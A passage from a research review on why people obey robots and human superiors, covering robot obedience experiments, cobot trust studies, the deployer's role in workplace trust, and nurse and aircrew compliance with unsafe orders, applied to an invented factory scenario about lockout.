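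The robots had less influence than a person, but most participants still practised for longer after a robot asked them to, and they found targets as accurately as those with a human coach. The civilians' averages may be a little low, because Haring and colleagues left out seven people who had not finished within the hour and who may have been among the most persistent.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

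Only one of these experiments found equal obedience to the robot and the human. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the shortened version of the shock generator, with ten switches. A professor gave the instructions to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

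This looks like strong evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor, but 20 people per group are too few to establish that. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a proportion p among n people, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. The same interval applies to both groups, and when the two are combined, the true difference could be as much as 21 points in either direction. The experiment is therefore compatible with the 12-point gap that Maj and colleagues later found, and with no gap.

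The procedure also makes differences hard to detect. When nearly everyone obeys a human, obedience to a robot can hardly be higher, and a robot with slightly less authority may not produce any more refusals. The ten-switch version seems to have this problem. In Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 experiment, which used only human experimenters, 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed every switch.

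That experiment also suggests that counting prods as well as refusals would measure obedience better. In a second condition, participants first taught the learner the material, which should have made them feel more responsible for the learner's mistakes. Nine of 40 then refused to go to the end, compared with four of 40 in the standard condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but participants who had taught the learner needed significantly more prods. A robot might likewise have to prod people more often than a professor does to get the same 90% to continue to the end, and a count of refusals alone would not show that.

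### A helper persuades better than a boss

Robots can also influence people by offering advice instead of prods. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had 32 volunteers solve memory and attention problems. Each volunteer gave an answer, heard a suggestion from the robot Pepper and then gave a final answer. For half of the volunteers, Pepper was the experimenter and the only one in the room with them. For the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

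The robot Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper's persuasiveness as a helper was about 60% for both men and women. When it was in charge, the figure was about 45% for women and 25% for men. With only 16 people in each role, the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

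In the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, each participant did one set of tasks in which the robot Pepper rewarded correct answers and another in which it penalised wrong ones. Pepper was more persuasive when it offered rewards. This does not show that people resist a robot with power over their money, because Pepper had that power in both roles. A worker may also fear being penalised for ignoring an employer's robot, which the experiment did not test because Pepper penalised people for wrong answers, not for ignoring its advice.

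The two roles differed in how participants met the robot, as well as in rank. Participants who met Pepper as a helper had just heard a human researcher introduce it. Those who met it as the experimenter walked into a room with no human in it, and most were visibly uncomfortable at first, according to Saunderson. Part of the helper's advantage may therefore have come from the researcher's introduction. On the packaging line, the robot might have authority but act like a helper. A supervisor could introduce it as a tool to make the job easier, and operators might then accept its advice about lockout more readily than they would accept an order.

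### Why do people obey robots at all?

Saunderson attributes Pepper's weakness as a boss to a lack of legitimacy. He argues that people accept an authority when they feel they share an identity with it and trust it to help them reach a common goal. Most of his participants were probably meeting a social robot for the first time and had no such relationship with it.

A robot can get its authority from a person, though. Chang, Rea and colleagues point out in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that the robot experimenters and coaches in earlier studies all needed a human researcher to introduce them in that role. They also describe an android built to look like a famous professor. It got people to do questionable things such as shredding documents, but its influence depended on people knowing what the professor had achieved. People may ignore a robot without such backing, as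 they did one that asked them to keep a safe distance from each other. The Manitoba researchers also thought that some of their participants might have been deferring to a person behind the robot, and an employer's robot would have the employer behind it.

But some people follow robots that nobody has introduced. In a field experiment in Agrawal and Williams's *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, a robot stood at the exit of a building and directed people to leave another way, and about 60% did. Chang and colleagues showed 942 people online videos of the robot Pepper. In some videos, Pepper behaved as if it were unusually capable or as if a person might be controlling it, for example by talking freely and by sensing what people were doing without looking at them. Viewers complied with more of Pepper's requests in those videos, even though they rated it as having less authority. Complying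 with a video takes little effort, but the result suggests that a robot can influence people without seeming like a boss.

Whether people obey a robot may still depend on who is supposed to be in charge. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi argue that people who outrank a robot find it easier to treat it as just a robot, and that they reject its unexpected requests faster. An operator who has supervised the robot since it arrived might therefore object sooner than one who has always taken instructions from it.

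People could also obey a robot because they think it knows best. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) studied teams doing manufacturing-style work. The robot allocated tasks better than a human worker did, and people preferred to let it do this. In the radar experiments, by contrast, several participants complained that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn. Haring and colleagues suggest this weakened the robots' authority.

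Trust in the robot's competence can't be the whole explanation, however. In the radar experiments, the human coaches used the same script as the robots, yet people practised more than twice as long for the humans. In Manitoba, some people kept obeying a robot they suspected was broken. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often treat compliance as a sign of trust, and that participants usually agree when asked whether trust was the reason. But their answers may not settle the matter, because someone who gave in to a robot they doubted may find it more comfortable to cite trust than pressure.

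Social discomfort fits those cases better. Dolinski and Grzyb propose that participants in a Milgram experiment want to avoid hurting the learner but also want to avoid hurting the experimenter. They tested this by varying who was in the room with the participant, with 40 people in each of four conditions. People obeyed more when the experimenter was present and less when the learner was.

A related account emphasises the fear of confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski report that Künstler compared the conditions of Milgram's research by whether participants had to clash with the experimenter to stop. On average, about 55% went to the end in conditions where stopping required a clash, compared with about 11% where it did not. The conditions differed in other ways too, but the gap is large.

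On both accounts, people should obey a robot less readily than a person, because a robot has no feelings to hurt and nobody needs to worry about being rude to it. The file-renaming and radar results fit that prediction. The shock experiment's results don't, but they are weak evidence against it because the experiment was small and left little room for a difference to show.

These accounts explain less easily why about half of the Manitoba participants obeyed a robot to the end. Participants may have reacted to it as if it were a person, which would explain why they bargained with it. Or they may not have wanted to let down the researchers who had set it up. Haring and colleagues suggest reminding people that a robot has no feelings to hurt. That might help people who react to the robot as if it were a person, but it would do nothing for an operator who is worried about disappointing a supervisor.

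The evidence fits several explanations, and more than one may be true. But the experiments suggest that people may obey a robot for reasons other than trust in it or fear of their employer. Many of the Manitoba participants had no employer to fear, at least in that room, and some doubted that the robot was working properly, but they obeyed anyway. So even in a plant where operators distrust the robot and have a credible promise that they won't be punished for stopping, some might give in because arguing is unpleasant.

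### Following a robot through smoke

The robot did not lead participants into apparent danger in any of these experiments. The closest case is an evacuation experiment at Georgia Tech, which Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway, an alarm sounded, and the robot offered to lead the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

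In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit. Science in Poland reports that most people followed its directions. In their own summary, the researchers say only that most people did not leave safely by the way they had come in, which would also include anyone who stayed with the robot and waited.

The experiment resembles the packaging line in that participants had recent evidence that the robot made mistakes and followed it anyway. But they had to act quickly in an unfamiliar building, and following a robot that appeared to be part of the emergency system was not foolish. They were also following the robot to escape danger, whereas on the packaging line, following the instruction creates the danger. The operator there also knows the machine and has time to lock it out, even if the missed target makes the operator feel rushed.

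### From the laboratory to the packaging line

Unlike employees, the participants in these experiments had no wages at stake. Haring and colleagues, for instance, paid their civilian participants a flat $30. Of the people asked to rename files, 46% continued for 80 minutes because a small robot with no power over them kept asking. The rate could be higher among workers whose robot reports to their employer.

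The physical danger, by contrast, should make operators less likely to obey. Nobody could get hurt renaming files or looking at radar images, and in the shock experiments the apparent victim was somebody else. Dolinski and Grzyb found that people obeyed less when the learner was in the room, which suggests that people give more weight to harm when it is close. The operator's own arm is in danger, but this will only strengthen their resistance if they have noticed the hazard.

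The robots also gave instructions on behalf of researchers, and people might do things for science that they would not do for a food company. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence against this. People obeyed just as much when a Milgram-style experiment was presented as a commercial marketing test. The authority in that experiment was human, so it is uncertain whether people would obey a company's robot as readily as a university's.

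The researchers had told the Manitoba participants in writing that they could leave, and many quoted this to the robot and then went back to work. An operator has a better argument than someone who is merely bored, because they can cite the lockout rule and perhaps point to a pressure gauge. Even so, having the right answer may help less than expected if the robot only asks again.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people become more or less willing to obey a robot as they get used to it. Participants typically spent about an hour with an unfamiliar robot. After six months of working beside the same one, an operator may find it easy to ignore, or may have stopped questioning its instructions.

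They do suggest that people may drop their first objection if the robot repeats itself. In the invented example from the start, 30 of 100 operators challenged the instruction. Suppose those 30 gave in at the rates seen in Manitoba. If the robot insisted, 46% would give in, leaving 16 who still refused. If a human supervisor insisted, 86% would give in, leaving only four. Those rates come from renaming files, where giving in only wastes time, so they probably overstate how many people would yield when they know they could lose an arm. Even so, the most dangerous moment might be when an operator has objected and the robot calls a supervisor who repeats its instruction.

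## What do studies of cobots show about trust in the robot and in the employer?

The employer chose the robot, decides what it records and will decide what happens to anyone who argues with it. When the robot on the packaging line calls a supervisor to back it up, the operator's response may therefore depend on trust in the employer as well as trust in the robot. Research on cobots has mostly studied trust in the robot, usually in the narrow sense of whether people feel safe beside a moving arm.

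### What a trust score measures

In 2016, Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb published a trust scale for industrial cobots. People rate how safe they felt co-operating with the robot, how reliable the robot and its gripper seemed, and how comfortable they were with its motion and pick-up speed. For *Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction* (2023), Borboni, Pagani and colleagues gave 40 volunteers a questionnaire based on these three components. In their experiment, a cobot carried 3D-printed parts to a person who put screws into them, while a camera tracked the person's body and the robot slowed down as the two got closer. The scale suits that task because someone working next to the arm needs to know whether it will hit them or drop something.

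But a person could give a robot full marks on all three parts without any opinion on whether it can correctly judge when a machine needs lockout. The robot on the packaging line might never touch anybody and still be wrong about the compressed air behind the jaw. A high score would show that the operator doesn't expect the robot to hurt them, but the danger is in following its advice about a different machine.

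Workers' own fears partly justify this focus on movement. Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022), in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, cite research in which manufacturing workers' main fear was that the robot would hit them. Their review covers 61 experiments on people sharing a workspace with a robot, 20 of which measured trust, mostly by questionnaire. The participants were much younger than workers in US machinery manufacturing, with an average age of 27 compared with almost 45. Only 13 of the 61 papers stated whether participants had used a cobot before.

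The mathematical models of trust that Hopko and colleagues describe also leave out the employer. In one, based on a Lego assembly task, a correct action by the robot raises trust by one unit and a mistake lowers it by one. A worker who suspects that the company bought the robot to cut jobs would get the same trust score as a worker who asked for it, if both had seen it make the same correct actions and mistakes.

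People who know cobots well seem to rate them higher for following instructions than for giving information or warnings. Pietrantoni, Favilla and colleagues (2024) surveyed 31 experts in nine European countries for *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture*. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave cobots 4.10 for doing exactly as instructed and 3.81 for succeeding at their tasks. Giving appropriate information and warning people of risks scored between 3.30 and 3.70, and being a good teammate scored lower still.

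The gap is modest, and with 31 people surveyed, the true gap could be smaller or larger. The experts were technical managers, technical specialists, and human-resources and safety staff, so the survey can't establish what line workers think. The experts trusted cobots most to follow a person's instructions, but on the packaging line the robot gives the instructions.

### When a cobot shows the wrong step

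In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017), participants built a toy race car with the humanoid cobot Baxter under a time limit. The robot handled the parts and showed each step on a screen. For some participants, it showed the wrong instructions for the first few steps. For others, it failed to pick up a part or made both mistakes. A comparison group worked with a robot that made no mistakes.

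The faults did not significantly change how trustworthy or competent people thought the robot was. Sarkar and colleagues considered this good news for makers of cheap robots that are sometimes inaccurate. It is less encouraging for safety if people trust a robot just as much after it gives them wrong instructions. However, a wrong step with a plastic car wastes little more than time, so participants had little reason to think worse of the robot. People might judge a robot much more harshly after a near miss at a machine.

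Sarkar and colleagues modelled their experiment on earlier research at the University of Hertfordshire, where people met a home-help robot in a house. In that research, people who saw the robot malfunction did rate it less trustworthy and less competent than people who saw it work properly. Yet when the robot made odd requests, such as to pour orange juice over a plant, more than half of the participants did what it asked.

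A trust rating is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. Some people who poured the juice may have thought that the request was part of the experiment, or that a plant didn't matter much. An operator could similarly give the packaging-line robot a low trust score in a staff survey and still follow its instructions.

### Do operators stop checking a cobot they trust?

In a review, Hopko and colleagues report that operators were less likely to intervene in a cobot's task when they trusted it and were familiar with it. This finding comes from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2020 paper by Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues. The review classes the paper's participants as a survey or convention population rather than factory staff. In this line of research, intervening meant taking over part of the robot's job, which people did more often when that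 part was risky.

Intervening less can be reasonable, because leaving a reliable robot alone saves effort. People who still step in when the stakes are high are using their trust sensibly. On the packaging line, however, the operator does the risky part, so they would have to refuse a step themselves rather than take over from the robot. Chen and colleagues' result makes it plausible that an operator who has worked happily with the robot for months will question it less, but they didn't measure this.

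People may also check less for reasons that have little to do with trust. Billing, Fraboni and colleagues (2025), in *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, summarise an experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which people who worked with a robot on an industrial inspection task found fewer defects on average than people who worked alone. Cymek and colleagues were studying social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the job. An operator who would normally check the jaws might likewise leave that check to the robot, even without a high opinion of the robot's judgement.

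### A cobot in a glass factory

Unlike participants in an hour-long laboratory study, factory workers have to keep working with the robot and live with how their manager interprets its results. In *Filtering Touch*, Barker and Jewitt (2021) describe how a researcher spent a week at a UK glass factory and another at a waste-sorting centre, following the workers' shifts, joining in where the sites allowed it, and recording eight interviews.

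The glass factory's machines shape molten glass into bottles, and workers brush oil onto the moulds, a job they call swabbing. The work is hot and smoky, and a brush that gets stuck can catch fire. The company had recently installed a cobot that can do up to half of the swabbing, working on one side of the moulds while an operator does the other.

Operators said that at first they hesitated to move into the cobot's path in case it hit them. One said he soon stopped thinking about it. Another explanation was that the bottle-making machine would keep closing on a hand in its mould, while the cobot was better at sensing people and less likely to hurt them.

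That is a reasonable view of the cobot, but the sealing jaws on the packaging line don't stop for people. An operator who is used to a robot that does stop might also trust what it says about the jaws. We can't tell from the glass factory whether this happens, because the cobot there did a physical job and gave nobody safety instructions.

Operators took longer to trust the cobot's work than its movements. One operator said that if the cobot swabs incorrectly and defects turn up later, "then you are to blame." Operators therefore had to judge when they could leave the swabbing to the cobot and when to do it by hand.

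Holding people responsible for a robot's mistakes gives them a reason to check its work, though it may seem unfair. Whether it would protect the packaging-line operator depends on what the employer blames people for. An operator who expects to be blamed for an injury has a reason to question the robot, but if the employer blames people for a slow line, the operator has a reason to go along with it.

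The cobot could also make a worker look better to management. A line specialist said that about 84 or 85% of his bottles used to be acceptable, and that he was now unhappy with anything below 90%. He said that the cobot made him look good, and he had come to love it and named it Deborah. A worker whose figures depend on a robot may be reluctant to interrupt it or report its faults.

Other operators valued the cobot for sparing them discomfort. Two said their health and wellbeing had improved because they spent less time in the heat and smoke. This outweighed their early concern about having to learn to swab twice as fast. Workers can come to like a robot for such reasons without any evidence that its advice is sound.

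Co-workers also influenced how people handled danger. The factory trained new operators to drop a tool if it was too hot, but one admitted not wanting to for fear of losing face. Another recalled colleagues making fun of a newcomer's soft hands. An operator on the packaging line might be willing to defy both the robot and the supervisor, but less willing to look timid in front of the crew.

At the waste-sorting centre, the company kept its new sorting robot in a separate section, largely to compare the robot's costs with those of human pickers. It estimated that having a person remove one item cost about a penny. The managing director observed that people need breaks and the robot doesn't. Conversations at the site revealed some anxiety about change. Since the robot barely altered the pickers' daily work, that anxiety was probably more about the company's plans than about anything the robot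 did.

These observations lasted only a week at each site. The accounts of losing the fear of collisions, expecting blame and gaining from higher output each rest largely on what one worker said. They are evidence that these attitudes exist in a real factory, but not of how common they are.

### The employer as a third party

Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Social Triad Model* that researchers should treat trust in a robot as involving three parties rather than two: the user, the robot and the deployer. In their model, the user holds the deployer responsible even if somebody else built or programmed the robot.

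Trust covers both competence and intentions. A user can judge much of a robot's competence by watching it work. But a robot has no good or bad will of its own, so a user who wonders whether it is on their side is wondering about the intentions of whoever put it there. Some people already seem to see it this way. When researchers asked participants to rate a robot's social qualities, some chose "does not apply" and explained that the robot had no agency or was serving somebody else.

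Cameron and colleagues also cite Komatsu (2016), who found that people who judged a robot's wrongdoing shifted some of the blame to its owner, but didn't shift blame from a human worker to that worker's manager. The glass-factory operator, however, expected the company to hold the nearest worker responsible for the cobot's defects. Outsiders might well blame the employer if the packaging-line robot led someone to lose a hand, but that would do little to reassure an operator who expects the employer to blame the worker.

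In the model, the deployer influences users even when it isn't present. An employer tells workers why the robot is there, sets the task and decides what counts as doing it well. The employer also gets information back, through performance reviews or the robot's recordings. So the operator who tells the robot that the jaws look live may also be telling a manager, either immediately or when somebody reads the log.

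People can think of the risk that a manager will exploit what a robot learns about employees, even when nobody has told them to worry about managers. Cameron and colleagues ran a workshop in which 11 volunteers built Lego models of robots that care for people. One imagined a robot that stressed employees could confide in. When the researchers asked everyone to turn their stories around, a participant realised that a manager could take advantage of what the robot had learned. The volunteers were young, however, and the robots were imaginary.

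### One robot arm, three workplaces

The model came from three attempts to run the same experiment. A participant sat opposite a cobot arm, with a set of narrow transparent tubes between them. The arm had the tubes' locations, but only the participant could see which tubes held bolts. The participant guided the arm over each bolt, and it lowered a magnetic tool to pull the bolt out. The researchers recorded speed and accuracy to find out whether graphic signs helped people work with the arm.

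The first attempt took place at a university, with staff and students who had joined a list of research volunteers. They could win one of five £10 vouchers, regardless of how they performed. Most were interested in research or robots, or liked helping the university. The task had nothing to do with their jobs or studies, so a poor result couldn't hurt them, and they raised few concerns about their data.

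The second attempt was at a non-unionised manufacturer that wanted cobots to keep its staff away from hazardous spot-welding equipment. The workers worried about retraining, safety and losing their jobs to robots, and some volunteered because they hoped it would help them keep their jobs. They also feared that the firm would use poor results to decide whom to make redundant. The task was no closer to their daily work than it had been for the university volunteers, but it involved fast, accurate, repetitive movements, which seemed similar enough to their jobs for a manager to draw conclusions from the results.

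The researchers responded by holding focus groups and co-design workshops, in which workers helped develop the signs and discussed how cobots could make their work safer. They also discussed whether the individual, the team or the firm would be responsible for a robot's operation. The researchers promised to give the firm only combined results. The firm would know who had taken part, because the sessions were in working hours, but not how anybody had performed or what they had said.

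This led the workers to see the research team, rather than their employer, as the deployer, and they agreed to take part. A later evaluation found that the workshops had considerably improved attitudes to cobots, although the robot and the task had stayed the same.

The third attempt, at an aerospace firm with a unionised workforce, never started. The firm had developed a robotic system but was struggling to introduce it because of staff concerns, and it was already in dispute with the union over automation. Workers dismissed the researchers' assurances of independence and saw management as the only deployer. They feared that the study would lead to changes they didn't want. Management didn't think workshops like those at the other factory were feasible, and worried that people's answers would reflect their view of the firm more than of the robot.

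Distrust of an employer clearly can decide whether workers will go near a robot at all, but it is harder to say how much it affects their trust once they are using one. The sites differed in their products, experience with robots and labour relations, and there was only one site of each kind. Even at the second factory, which offers the closest comparison, several things changed at once. Workers there had previously seen only caged industrial robots, so the workshops may have reassured them about the machines as well as about who would see their results.

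The aerospace case also suggests a bias in the research. Experiments don't take place where relations between workers and management are bad enough. Published factory studies may therefore come mostly from workplaces where workers trust their employer more than usual, with the least evidence from those where fear is most likely to keep people quiet.

The model is untested. Cameron and colleagues developed it from the three cases, and they propose experiments that could check it. One would give people the same robot but tell some that the company had bought it for safety and others that it was there to raise output. The model predicts less trust when people are suspicious of the deployer, even if the robot behaves identically. It also predicts that a friendly gesture, such as apologising for bad advice, can backfire by seeming manipulative to workers who distrust the company.

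### Borrowed authority or inherited suspicion?

The employer's backing could make an operator more or less likely to follow a robot's instructions. It could give the robot authority, as the researchers' backing did in the obedience experiments, so the packaging-line operator might obey it more readily than they would obey the same robot in a laboratory.

The social triad model suggests that workers who distrust their employer will doubt the robot more. If they think the company puts output ahead of their safety, they have reason to see the advice "lockout isn't needed" as a shortcut that benefits the company. An operator at the aerospace firm might have doubted the advice for that reason before looking at the machine.

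Research on software that stands in for a manager offers some support for both views. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what they call manager clone agents. These AI systems are trained on a manager's messages and decisions, and can attend meetings, answer staff and approve requests for the manager. In six workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote short stories about such agents in their own workplaces and then acted out how they would respond.

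Participants expected people's trust in the agent to come from their trust in the person it represented. One manager said people would be more open with it than with a generic agent, because it would be like talking to someone they knew. The manager also thought an agent would have more influence than a human assistant, since "it's your leader's clone." But this trust could run out. Workers said they would feel devalued if a manager sent the agent to one-to-one meetings, and one asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him.

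Workers also expected to be blamed for the agent's mistakes. One said that if she followed its advice and the result was bad, "I'm probably the one who takes the fall." Managers feared blame too, and one imagined coming back to find that he was being blamed for things his agent had said. If both are right, nobody would want to take responsibility for a bad instruction. A supervisor could let the packaging-line robot speak for the company while the line was running well, then deny having approved its advice after an accident.

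Some workers also said they wouldn't know whether a message came from the manager or only from the agent. An operator would have the same difficulty if the robot said that the supervisor wanted the carton out now. The operator may know that the robot can be wrong about the jaws, but can't easily tell whether refusing the robot would also mean refusing the supervisor.

The agents in these workshops were imaginary and mostly set in offices, and none of the stories that Hu and colleagues report involved dangerous machinery. Workers also spoke in front of managers, which may have made them more polite, although the researchers encouraged them to disagree. The workshops help identify what people hope and fear, but they can't establish how people would behave.

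### Private doubt and outward compliance

The two predictions can both be true, because operators can doubt a robot and still obey it. Distrust of the employer may lead fewer operators to believe the robot, while the employer's power leads more of them to follow it anyway.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that everyone who believes the robot complies, along with some of those who doubt it. Then

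P(comply) = P(believe) + P(doubt) × P(comply, given doubt)

Suppose a robot tells 100 operators at each of two plants to reach into a machine. At the first plant, workers trust the employer, and 80 believe the robot. Half of the 20 who doubt it feel able to object, so 90 people comply. At the second, workers distrust and fear the employer, and only 50 believe the robot, but 40 of the 50 who doubt it comply anyway. At both plants 90 people comply, but 40 of them at the second plant act against their own judgement, compared with 10 at the first.

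The difference matters when the employer tries to fix the problem. Suppose each plant trains its operators with examples of the robot's mistakes, and this halves the number who believe it. At the first plant, belief falls to 40 and compliance falls from 90 to 70, because half of the 60 doubters object. At the second, belief falls to 25, but compliance falls only to 85, because 60 of the 75 doubters still go along with the robot. Most of the operators at the second plant who learned of the danger through the training still reach in.

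A trust questionnaire would be misleading at the second plant, because low scores would make workers seem unlikely to follow bad advice. But the scores might not be low, because workers who fear that the firm will use their results against them have the same reason to hide their opinions.

A worker with private doubts could also quietly find a workaround, much as a glass-factory operator could swab a mould by hand when unsure of the cobot.

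### What involving workers could change

The non-unionised factory is the most hopeful of the three cases, but an employer can't simply copy it, because the researchers won the workers over partly by taking the employer's place as deployer. A food company that owns the packaging-line robot, employs the operators and sets the targets can't credibly present itself as independent. It would have to earn the workers' trust as the deployer, or let somebody else, such as a union or an outside safety body, control the records that worry them most.

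More trust in the robot can also be the wrong goal. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that their work is about raising trust, and that overtrust may need a different approach. Workshops that make operators fond of the robot could make them less likely to question it. Confidence that the company will treat an objection fairly protects operators, and they can have it while thinking that the robot is often wrong. Operators could develop both this confidence and an awareness of the robot's errors by helping to choose which jams it may advise on, deciding who can read its log, and testing it with cases in which they know it will fail.

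Managers may not see why the log matters so much. Emaminejad and Akhavian (2023), in *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots*, interviewed 11 US construction professionals, most of them executives or managers. Only three expressed concern when asked about privacy and security. At the non-unionised factory, workers' main worries included what the firm might do with people's results. The comparison is loose because the industries and questions were different, but managers who will read the data have less reason to fear it than the workers it describes.

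The interviewees disagreed about whether trust in cobots has to start with management or with workers, and most favoured a mix of the two. Managers would pay for the robots and the training, while workers would try the robots out and report problems. Several interviewees also wanted a manual override, which would help if the robot itself were about to do something dangerous. On the packaging line, an override would stop the robot's advice but would not cut power to the jaws.

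Some participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops wanted a different safeguard, a protected right to deal with a human instead of a manager's agent. One manager suggested limiting the agent to decisions she had approved in advance and having it alert her about anything else. A plant could apply both ideas to lockout. The robot could explain the standard procedure, but only a named person could tell an operator that clearing a jam didn't require lockout. The operator would then know who gave the instruction, and the supervisor couldn't blame the robot for it. This would work only if the operator could also refuse the supervisor's instruction.

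## How do people respond to unsafe orders from human superiors?

Researchers have mostly used hospitals and aircraft to study whether people refuse a superior's unsafe order, because juniors there take orders from seniors every day and a wrong order can kill someone. The results provide a baseline for obedience to robots. If people rarely refuse a human boss, a robot with much less authority than a supervisor could still get someone hurt.

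### An overdose ordered by telephone

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 hospital nurses who did not know they were taking part. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned each nurse on night duty and told them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. None of the nurses had met him. Hospital rules didn't allow medication orders by telephone, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list.

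Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug, which was really a sugar pill, before a hidden observer stopped them. In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe.

In the invented packaging line example, half of the operators noticed the danger, and 60% of those who noticed spoke up. About half of the nurses noticed the overdose, but only about one in 11 or 12 of those who noticed refused, assuming that the one nurse who refused had noticed it.

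The nurses who noticed the dose seem to have deferred mainly out of trust, though fear and habit may have played a part. They said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. People at the hospital broke the rule against telephone orders so often that another breach didn't alert the nurses to a problem. A supervisor who regularly tells operators to skip lockout for small jams could weaken the lockout rule in the same way.

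Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were not the nurses who had been tested. Most were students, and they had no impatient doctor on the phone, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how far people misjudge themselves. But an employer who asks operators whether they would refuse an unsafe order will probably get answers that overstate how often they would. Simply Psychology also describes a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, in which 414 adults predicted how people would behave in Milgram's shock experiment. They expected much less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the real figure didn't significantly change their predictions about themselves.

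### A familiar drug and a colleague to ask

Eleven years after Hofling's experiment, Rank and Jacobson tested 18 nurses with another telephone order for an overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could consult their colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

Both experiments were small, but chance can't explain the gap between their results. The Wilson formula used earlier for the shock experiment gives an estimated true rate of obedience of 78% to 99% where 21 out of 22 people obeyed, and 3% to 33% where 2 out of 18 did.

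It is harder to tell what caused the gap, because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once. They concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects, and can talk to each other as they normally would, won't give an overdose just because a doctor orders it. This is plausible, because a nurse who has given Valium many times can picture what too much of it would do, while a nurse given an unfamiliar drug has only the label and may suppose that the doctor knows something it leaves out. A colleague can also confirm that the dose is wrong and help the nurse feel less alone in saying so. Using a known doctor's name seems a less likely cause, since a known doctor should have more authority than a stranger, though nurses may also find it easier to question a doctor they know.

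People sometimes follow unsafe orders even when knowledgeable colleagues are nearby. According to Simply Psychology, Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated child whose heart had stopped or was failing. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug, and 24 teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to do so when their members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. This is probably better evidence than either telephone experiment because it is recent and involved professional teams at several sites, although no real patient was at risk.

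An operator who learned the packaging line from the robot is much like Hofling's nurses, and may have nobody to ask at the end of a late shift. An experienced operator with a colleague at the next machine is more like the nurses who refused to give the Valium. If the comparison holds, a plant that uses the robot to run the line with fewer people could make it harder for operators to refuse unsafe instructions, because they would have fewer colleagues to ask.

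### Silence in cockpits and hospitals

Nurses have to act to carry out an unsafe order, but often a junior only has to keep quiet while a senior makes a mistake. In a 2022 experiment by Violato and colleagues, also described by Simply Psychology, 59 students training as paramedics or respiratory therapists watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight students directly challenged the anaesthetist and 21 did not.

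Surveys suggest that working professionals keep quiet at least as often. *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members, who said they had stayed silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up about safety. Silence was most common among first officers, who rank below the captain, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure.

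The reasons for keeping quiet also differed by job. HuffPost reported that first officers often feared being labelled troublemakers, whereas flight attendants mainly feared punishment. Some crew members thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

The figures for US nurses are similar. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation*, from the critical-care nurses' association AACN, reports that 53% of those who see a mistake in patient care confront the person directly and express their concerns in full, as do 47% of those who see a rule broken. These figures don't separate mistakes by seniors from mistakes by peers, and the remainder would include anyone who raised only part of a concern.

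Repeating an unsafe order back can look like a safety check even when nobody questions the order. Stanford Health Care's *Patient Safety Lessons Learned* describes a doctor who barked an order for ten times the normal dose of a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure. The nurse repeated the order to make sure she had heard it correctly, but didn't question the dose. The patient's blood pressure rose too high, though without lasting harm. If a robot asks its operator to confirm each step, the operator could likewise say "guard open, lockout not required" and reach in without questioning the instruction.

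### Speaking up about a weak plank

Surveys depend on people remembering their silence and admitting to it. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) set out to observe it instead in *Walking the Plank*. They contrast safety voice, which means speaking up about a hazard, with safety silence, which means withholding a concern. Someone who sees no danger may also say nothing, so a researcher has to find out what people were worried about, as well as what they said, to identify safety silence.

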